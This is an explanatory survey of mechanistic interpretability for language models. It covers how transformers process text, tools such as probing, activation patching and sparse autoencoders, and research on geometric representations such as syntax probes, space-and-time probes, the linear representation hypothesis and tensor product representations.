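# Geometric representations and processing stages in language models

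## How a transformer processes text, and what the two claims say

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly built layers. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers, and its successor GPT-3 has 96. Between input and output, the text exists only as lists of numbers. Engineers specify how a model learns, but nobody specifies what those numbers come to represent. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's subject as the internal mechanisms of a network in relation to its behaviour.

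Researchers in this field make two claims about how a language model is organised as a whole. The geometry claim is that the lists of numbers, treated as points in space, form shapes that match the structure of what they represent. For example, the months of the year might lie on a ring. The stage claim is that different ranges of layers do different jobs. Some researchers add that language models resemble the human brain in one or both of these ways.

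### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a capable model continues with "Rome". A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word such as "Colosseum" may take up several tokens, but for simplicity we treat each of the four words here as one.

The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. Word order also matters, so in the standard account, which *Failure by Interference* (2025) follows, the model combines the embedding with a positional encoding, a vector that marks the token's position in the text. Many recent models encode position later, inside the attention step.

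The four vectors now start four running totals, one at each token position. Every layer computes something from the totals and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call such a running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At each position, one layer does the following:

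state after the layer = state before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so what a layer contributes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its opposite.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the position of "in", the head computes one vector from the current state (the query) and one from the state at each of the four positions (the keys). It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get four scores and scales them down. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.05 for "The", 0.80 for "Colosseum", 0.10 for "is" and 0.05 for "in".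 The head computes a third vector from the state at each position (the value), averages the values using these weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at "in". A layer has many heads that work in parallel, each on a small slice of the space, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream vector and its input weights, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares the input weights to a pattern detector and the output vector to a stored value that the pattern retrieves. In the example,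 a neuron might respond to a Roman landmark combined with a question about place, and add a vector that favours "Rome". Since MLPs never mix positions and heads obtain everything from the stream, components can affect one another across layers and positions only through the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position, "in", to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "Rome", "Italy" and "Paris" had logits of 5, 3 and 1 and were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to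 the text and repeats the procedure. Apart from a rescaling step, the final logit of "Rome" is a sum of contributions from the embedding, every head and every neuron, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the shapes discussed here already exist in two or three dimensions.

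Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the sentiment of a film review varied along the direction (0.6, 0.8). We can read an activation's sentiment by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching entry in the direction and adding the results. The activation (2, 1) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, a favourable review, and (−1, −1) gives −1.4, an unfavourable one. Moving an activation at right angles to this direction, along (0.8, −0.6), changes something else about it but leaves the sentiment reading the same. Neither number represents sentiment by itself. There is little reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to do so, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the model would behave exactly the same if the whole space were rotated together with all the matrices that interact with it. An individual MLP neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own, because the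 nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. A single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace. In three dimensions, all points of the form (x, y, 0) make up a two-dimensional subspace, and projecting the activation (3, 1, 5) onto it gives (3, 1, 0). Representing two independent quantities, such as a city's latitude and longitude, requires at least a plane. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

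A manifold can be curved. For example, the twelve months could lie 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. December and January would then be neighbours, 0.52 apart, and January and July would be at opposite ends, 2 apart. On a straight line with the months numbered from 1 to 12, December and January would be the farthest pair. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. The point halfway along the straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle, where there is no month, so an experimenter who wants to turn January into July gradually has to move along the circle. Adding a third coordinate that rises steadily turns the circle into a helix, which can represent the year as well as the month. Researchers have reported both circles and helices in real models.

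### The tools

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a language model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the classic case, a classifier for a linguistic property such as part of speech. The researcher runs the language model on labelled sentences, saves the activations of one layer, fits the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the probe is linear, its weights also define a direction along which the property varies.

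Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures what changes in the output. Zero ablation replaces the contribution with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Zero-ablating an entire layer lets the residual stream pass through unchanged. Researchers can also ablate a direction. For example, removing the sentiment part from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose sentiment reading is 0. Ablation can produce activations unlike any that occur in normal operation, and a model may fail for that reason alone.

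Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input and measures the change in output. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved version, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for every component of interest. The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence would locate components that handle the language.

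The direction of the patch also matters, as a toy example from the same paper shows. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a model uses a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together. When activations from this intact run are patched into a run on random words, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. When activations from random words are patched into the intact run, disrupting either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Patching intact activations into a corrupted run therefore tests which components are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into an intact run tests which are necessary to maintain it. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, the pattern reverses, so restoring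 either one is enough but disrupting either one has no effect, even though both matter.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, a cost that Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, contrast with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. The estimate for a component is the difference between its two activations times the gradient of the output measure:

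estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Here a is the original activation, a′ its replacement, and M the output measure, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The true effect is M(a′) − M(a). The estimate matches it if M is a straight line between a and a′, but can be far off otherwise. With M(a) = a², going from 1 to 3 has a true effect of 8 and an estimated effect of 4. Going from 0 to 2 has a true effect of 4 and an estimated effect of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this failure for components whose gradient is close to zero. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in real models to nonlinear steps after the patched component. They therefore treat attribution patching as a way to screen many components with little compute, and further correct the estimates that look unreliable.

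A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active parts at a time. It has more parts than the activation has dimensions, and its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activity of the parts. Each part contributes along its own direction, and these directions are the sparse autoencoder features. Researchers use this method because they suspect that models represent more properties in an activation than it has dimensions, which would make individual neurons respond to several unrelated things.

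Representational similarity analysis compares two systems that have no units in common, such as a model and a brain. Researchers present both systems with the same items, measure the distance between each system's responses to every pair of items, and correlate the two lists of distances. If the distances in a model are 1 between "dog" and "cat", 4 between "dog" and "truck", and 5 between "cat" and "truck", and the corresponding distances in a brain recording are 10, 38 and 52, the correlation is almost perfect, even though the scales differ and nobody has matched the model's neurons to the brain's. Because the method compares only distances, two systems can get a high score even if they produce their responses in very different ways.

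### The two claims

The geometry claim is that relations among activations mirror relations among the things they represent. This is stronger than saying that activations have a shape, which is true of any set of points. Activations for ordered quantities should lie in that order, those for quantities that repeat should form a loop, and those for similar items should be near each other. The simplest case is a single direction that represents sentiment. The claim does not require individual neurons to have meanings.

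The stage claim is that a model's layers form functional stages, which are contiguous ranges of layers that each do a recognisably different job from the ranges before and after. The alternative is that all layers do much the same work, each improving the prediction a little. A steady change from the first layer to the last would fit both views equally well, so evidence for stages has to show a change in the kind of work the layers do. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages, but allows that their boundaries are fuzzy and that more than one stage can be under way at once.

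Either claim could be true without the other. A model could arrange its representations of the months in a ring in an early layer and keep that ring unchanged through the last layer. A model could also use different layers for different jobs without having any geometry that anyone can interpret. The claims are connected when the geometry changes with depth, because such a change may mark where the model moves from one job to the next.

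### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Each claim has stronger and weaker versions, and much of the disagreement arises because people use evidence for a weak version to support a strong one.

| Strength | Geometry claim | Stage claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe recovers the property, or distances between activations follow its structure | Some measurement of the activations changes character between ranges of layers | Probes with controls, distance comparisons, layer-by-layer measurements |
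| Used | Changing the structure changes the output in the way the structure predicts | Disabling a range of layers harms the job proposed for it more than other jobs | Ablation and activation patching, with control interventions |
| Shared across models | The same structure appears in models that differ in design and training | The same jobs appear in the same order | The same tests on several families of models |
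| Brain-like in outcome | Activations predict brain recordings or share their distance structure | Successive layers match successive brain areas or moments | Brain alignment scores, including representational similarity analysis |
| Brain-like in organisation | Model and brain distribute information among their parts in a similar way | Model and brain divide the work among their parts in a similar way | Maps of specialised parts in both, and the effects of disabling them |
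| Brain-like in mechanism | Similar processes produce the structure | Similar operations carry out the jobs | Causal accounts of both systems at the same level of detail |

Decodability is the easiest to establish, but a good probe score can still mislead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed because the activations identify the word and most words belong to only one category. One remedy is a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and measure how much better it does on the real property. If the probe learns the random labels equally well, its score shows only that it can memorise words.

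Showing that a model uses the information a probe can decode requires an intervention. High probe accuracy establishes that some direction in the activations predicts a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the claim that the model encodes the concept as unproven until someone shows that the model uses it. An activation may contain information that no later layer depends on. It may also influence the output even when a probe can decode little from it, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues for image models.

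One successful intervention is weak evidence. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. Interventions need controls as much as probes do, since a large enough disturbance anywhere will change the output. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cautions that decodable information and an effect on behaviour do not by themselves establish that an attention head has a particular role. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that several kinds of evidence can agree while each has an explanation unrelated to the variable of interest. For the geometry claim, an intervention on the plane that contains the ring of months can show that the plane matters, but it cannot single out two axes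 within the plane as the meaningful ones, because every rotation of the axes describes the same plane.

Whether a structure recurs across models is a separate question from whether the models use it. Researchers could find a ring of months in twenty models without testing whether any of them uses it, and careful interventions on one model provide little evidence about another. Evidence from different model families is stronger than evidence from several sizes of the same family, because models in a family share most of their design and often their training data.

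Comparisons with the brain need the most care because "brain-like" can mean similar in outcomes, organisation or mechanism. A person and a pocket calculator agree that 7 × 8 is 56, but that agreement alone doesn't show how either is built. Brain alignment, a score for how well model activations predict recorded brain activity or share its distance structure, is also evidence about outcomes. Organisation is which parts do what and which of them have access to which information. Mechanism is the operations themselves, which can differ even when outcomes and organisation are similar. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares language models with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain posts a small selection of its information to a shared hub that many processes draw on. The paper claims that language models have many of the functional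 properties of such a hub but only some of the architectural ones. According to the theory, the brain's hub broadcasts through recurrent loops, while in a transformer the broadcast happens within a single pass through the layers.

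## What probes find in the activations

Much of the evidence for the geometry claim comes from probes and distance comparisons, which don't alter the model. On their own, these methods can show only that a property is decodable, which is the weakest version of the claim.

### Word analogies and parse trees

The oldest results predate transformers and come from word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that year that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", comes close to the vector for "queen". Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with "king" at (5, 1), "man" at (2, 1) and "woman" at (2, 4). The result is then (5, 4). If "queen" lies there, the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", and that step is a direction for gender. In *The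 Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note that later work raised concerns about the result, including a 2016 paper by Linzen, a co-author of the 2026 study. One problem is that the usual test excludes the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the closest word is often "king" itself.

Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence. A language model computes a new activation for every occurrence, so its activations can also reflect how the words in a sentence relate to each other. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for grammar in the distances between activations. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased cats", the tree links "the" to "dog", and both "dog" and "cats" to "chased", so "the" and "cats" are three links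 apart.

The structural probe is a matrix B that transforms the difference between two words' activations, h_i and h_j. The squared length of the result is the probe's distance:

d(i, j) = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the numbers of links in a collection of parsed sentences, using the same B for every sentence. B's output usually has far fewer dimensions than the activations (64 in several later studies), so B picks out a subspace, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the syntactic subspace.

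Squared distances can match the number of links between words in trees where ordinary distances can't. If B sends the four words of the example to (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from "the" to "cats" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can't represent a tree in which a verb has three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents. Two points can be 1 from the verb and 2 from each other only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another.

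Software recovers a tree by connecting the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm for this step. Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for ELMo, a recurrent network, and for BERT, an early transformer, but not for their baselines. The method ignores the type and direction of each link, so *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds angles to the distances. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses the original version, fitting one structural probe at each checkpoint along the residual stream of current models.

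All the linked words in my example are neighbours, so a probe that used only word order would recover the tree perfectly. Linked words are often neighbours in real text too. "The dog near the cats barked" is a better test, because "dog" depends on "barked", four words later, while "cats", right next to "barked", does not. A high score on ordinary sentences means little until researchers compare it with the score from word order alone.

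### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe's results can reflect information in the text, such as word order, and also what the probe learned from its labelled training examples. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it detects the word "walk".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises in this way. For a probe that assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "walk" might count as an adjective in every sentence. Selectivity is the difference between the accuracies on real and random tags:

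selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of real tags and 71.2 per cent of random tags right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of real tags right but also 92.8 per cent of random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on real grammar and 93.0 per cent on nonsense. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on the tagging task from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

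An untrained baseline instead measures how much of the score depends on what the model learned in training. Hewitt and Liang put recurrent layers with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors and probed the result. The table shows their figures for predicting tags with linear probes and links with bilinear probes, the equivalent for pairs of words.

| Activations | Tags: accuracy | Tags: selectivity | Links: accuracy | Links: selectivity |
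|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tags, the untrained layers come within 0.3 points of the accuracy of ELMo's second layer. But the probe on the second layer is much worse at memorising random labels, so it has higher selectivity and probably relies less on recognising words. This suggests that the second layer learned more about parts of speech in training than the small difference in accuracy would imply. On links, which depend on the rest of the sentence, the untrained layers are clearly worse in both accuracy and selectivity.

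*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as trivial memorisation exercises that look nothing like language, since "love" has to be a noun everywhere or a verb everywhere. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. I think this is right, because an activation that identifies a word is enough to look up its random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who has the activations, which also counts the effort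 of learning them. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity as a sign only that we cannot tell what the probe has used.

More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The probes predict which activations, patched into another run, will recover the right answer. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. Random tags for each word would not test for this shortcut. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 real probes beat their controls,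 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Places and dates

The best-known probes of the following years were trained to predict real-world quantities. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used six datasets: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City; historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and dated newspaper headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each item through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion, and saved every layer's activation at the item's last token. A linear probe then predicted the latitude and longitude, or the date, as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.

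Gurnee and Tegmark measured the fit on unseen names by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, which they attribute to Llama-2's larger training set. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the results noticeably worse, so the representation depends somewhat on context.

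The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The error in the last two columns is the share of names whose predictions land closer to a given name's true position than that name's own prediction does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Names | Number | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
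| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden neurons was hardly better than a linear one and sometimes worse, so the information the probes use is available along linear directions. But Gurnee and Tegmark point out that this information may not be location. A model could have one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on, without representing where these countries are. The probe could learn from its labels that France is at about 47 degrees north and weight the "in France" direction accordingly. It would then place both Paris and Marseille at 47 degrees, which is close enough for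 a high R² on a map of the world. In that case the probe would supply the coordinates, and the model would represent only which country each city is in.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any names from a given country, state, borough, century, decade or year, then tested them on the omitted names. If the model had only a separate direction for each country, a probe trained without French names could not place France. The error for the world more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far from chance. The error for New York came close to chance, and the error for historical figures barely changed. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location, and concede that a hierarchy of categories that cross national borders could produce the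 same pattern. The results for dates seem to me more convincing than those for places.

Gurnee and Tegmark's most famous image is a recognisable map of the world, drawn from the activations of layer 50. The probe learned the directions that serve as the map's axes. A space of 8,192 dimensions has an enormous number of flat views, and training selects the one that looks most like a map. With 8,192 places or fewer, a linear probe could almost always reproduce any coordinates exactly, including random ones. The image is informative because there were many more names than dimensions and every point in it comes from the test set. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the few dozen directions along which the activations vary most, which were chosen without using the labels. The probes needed far fewer directions to predict the order accurately than to predict the exact values. This is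 consistent with the model having its own coordinate system, which the probe must convert into degrees and years.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The place and date probes and the word analogies both rely on straight directions. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to concepts in general. Park, Choe and Veitch gave it a mathematical form in 2024 and distinguished three things people had meant by it: that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

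*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definitions. Let λ(x) be the final activation for a text x, and γ(y) the unembedding vector of a token y, so that the logit of y is the dot product of the two. A concept such as gender consists of word pairs like "king" and "queen". It has a direction γ̄ on the output side if, for every pair,

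γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ̄

where α is a positive number that can differ between pairs. This is the word analogy again, now for the vectors that a language model uses to score its next token. The measurement version follows directly, because softmax makes the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equal to the difference between their logits:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ̄

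A linear probe along γ̄ therefore measures how likely the model is to output "queen" rather than "king". If α is 2 and λ(x) · γ̄ is 0.5, the model gives "queen" e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7 times the probability of "king".

In the intervention version, moving the activation along a direction λ̄ should raise the probability of the concept without changing the probabilities of unrelated concepts. For example, a step that turns "king" into "queen" should not also turn English into French. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the second requirement as P(z | ℓ + αℓ̄) = P(z | ℓ), where ℓ and ℓ̄ are the activation and the direction in suitable coordinates, α is the step size, and z is the unrelated concept. A probe cannot test this because it does not change the activations.

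The model's predictions don't determine which coordinates are suitable for measuring distances and angles between activations. For example, the dot product of an activation (2, 3) and an unembedding vector (1, 1) is 5. If we halve the first number of every activation and double the first number of every unembedding vector, these two become (1, 3) and (2, 1). Their dot product is still 5 and the model's predictions are the same, but the distances and angles between activations have changed. Park and colleagues address this by defining a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which unrelated concepts are at right angles. It also lets them compute the direction λ̄ from γ̄.

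*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If gender varies along a line, it still does after any stretching of the axes, but stretching can change whether gender and language are at right angles. It can also change which of two activations is closer to a third, at least at the final layer. Comparisons with human perception usually rely on claims about which activations are closer.

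### Colour, pitch, emotion and taste

People judge orange to be similar to red and yellow, and purple to be similar to red and blue, so hues form a circle. A single straight direction cannot represent this circle, or the circles that researchers have reported for weekdays and months. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) asked whether language models arrange colours, pitches, emotions and tastes as people do, and in which layers.

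Singh and Chopra used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B, and trained no probe. They put each item into a short prompt, such as "The description of color given as #9B081A", where the code specifies a shade by its amounts of red, green and blue. For pitch, the prompt included a frequency in hertz. They took the activation at the last token in every layer and computed the cosine distance between every pair of items. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the items on a two-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible.

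The human data for colour, pitch and taste came from published similarity judgements and confusion experiments. For emotion, Singh and Chopra computed distances from people's ratings of how pleasant, arousing and dominant each emotion word is. They used representational similarity analysis to measure the rank correlation between the model's distances and the human ones. They also used Procrustes analysis, which rotates one map to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. The paper plots the scores by layer but doesn't give their numerical values.

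Colours formed a circle that matched the human one best in the early-middle layers. The match then weakened in all four models, with a brief recovery in Qwen. Pitches lined up along an arc in the intermediate layers, and the arc became distorted later. The map of tastes resembled the human one early on but deteriorated quickly, and its pairwise distances matched less well than its overall shape. Emotions became clearly arranged by pleasantness and arousal and largely stayed that way through the later layers. The paper describes emotion as an exception to the transient perceptual geometry in its title and abstract.

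Two checks support these findings. Isomap, a mapping method that follows distances along a curved surface, produced similar pictures, and Singh and Chopra recomputed the scores on 1,000 random resamples of the items to get confidence intervals. The resampling may be flawed because it draws items with replacement, so some appear more than once, and an item is at distance zero from its own copy in both the model and the human data. These pairs inflate the correlation unless they are discarded, and Singh and Chopra don't mention discarding them.

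The study has no untrained model and no shuffled labels for comparison. The prompts concern me more. A frequency in hertz is a number, so a model that represented only the order of the numbers would put the pitches in the right order without representing anything about sound. A colour code contains the amounts of red, green and blue, from which a hue circle can be calculated. An easy check would have been to put the same numbers in prompts about something else, such as prices, and see whether the arc remained. The shape of the maps can also mislead, because two-dimensional maps tend to bend any ordered series into an arch. Choosing the best of several dozen layers also gives a higher score than a typical layer would, even if the differences between layers are noise.

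The rise and fall across layers is harder to explain away, because the prompts are the same in every layer. The arrangement of these items does change in some way with depth. It is unclear whether this change is specifically perceptual, and Singh and Chopra warn against reading the match as evidence of human-like perception.

### Symbols bound to roles

Directions and circles each describe the values of one property, but a sentence combines several. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy and colleagues propose that neural networks solve it with tensor product representations, which their coauthor Smolensky introduced in the 1980s. In these representations, a structure consists of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role,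 such as subject or object. For each pair, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector to produce a table, then adds the tables together.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), and we leave out the verb. "Cats" as subject is then a table with (1, 2) in its first column and zeros in its second. Adding "dogs" as object puts (3, 1) in the second column. For "dogs chase cats" the columns trade places, so the two sentences differ. Adding the bare word vectors would have given (4, 3) for both. The full proposal allows the network to stretch, rotate and shift the result:

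activation ≈ W (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector of the i-th filler, rᵢ is the vector of its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b are the same for all inputs.

A method called DISCOVER tests this. The researcher decides which fillers and roles each input contains, and fits the vectors, W and b so that the equation reproduces the network's activations. The researcher then replaces the real activations with the equation's output. If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information needed to produce them.

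McCoy and colleagues started with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They used four network designs, including two transformers, and trained each ten times on each task. Roles that gave a letter's position from both ends of the list worked best, with an average accuracy of at least 0.973 for every combination of design and task. Giving all letters the same role failed. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours also failed by comparison, although this scheme had 729 roles to fit instead of 21. These comparisons serve the same purpose as a control task, because they show that having many parameters is not enough to make the equation fit.

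In seven language models, the study applied the equation to the activation at the full stop after a list or sentence, on the hypothesis that this activation stores what came before. A separately trained network could reconstruct the preceding words from both the original activation and the equation's version of it. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on the parse tree. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the geometry contains entire parse trees, though the structural probe uses the activations of all the words, not just the one at the full stop.

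For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the network reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences from the real activations and 96 per cent from the equation's version of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activations are approximately symbolic and that the equation removes the noise. But the equation receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can supply information that the real activations contain only faintly. The researchers acknowledge that a good fit does not show that the network has everything the equation has.

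The main experiment used GPT-OSS alone, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. This time, values computed from the equation replaced the input's activations in every layer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The model still had to work out each answer from the substituted values, so the result concerns how it stores a problem rather than how it solves one.

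The study then edited real activations by subtracting one bound pair and adding another. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked in 97.8 per cent of cases. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked in 98.0 per cent, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent. DISCOVER therefore shows more than any probe can, because the edits changed the answers as the proposed structure predicts.

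How far this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Activations could still be sums of concept vectors if "cats as subject" had its own direction, unrelated to "cats as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without some combinations, then tested it on those. When an input contains three unfamiliar pairs, guessing which filler goes where succeeds one time in six. DISCOVER did far better than guessing for most networks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. In most of these cases, then, the vectors for a word in different roles must be systematically related.

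A linear probe would still succeed on such activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) gives an example from a network that tracks a board game. If each of 64 squares can be in three states, linear probes need 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. The tensor product builds all of them from 64 square vectors and three state vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) derives a range of existing interpretability methods from the assumption that activations have this form. On this view, the directions that linear probes find are real but not independent, and a list of them omits how the model composes them. Circular representations are also compatible with roles, since the fillers could lie on a circle.

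DISCOVER requires a person to specify the roles in advance, and so far McCoy and colleagues have tried it on short inputs built from templates. It also cannot distinguish tensor products from several related schemes that are special cases of the same equation. The equation describes the finished activations, but the study does not explain how a network computes them or why training produces them.

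## Why text statistics would produce geometric structure

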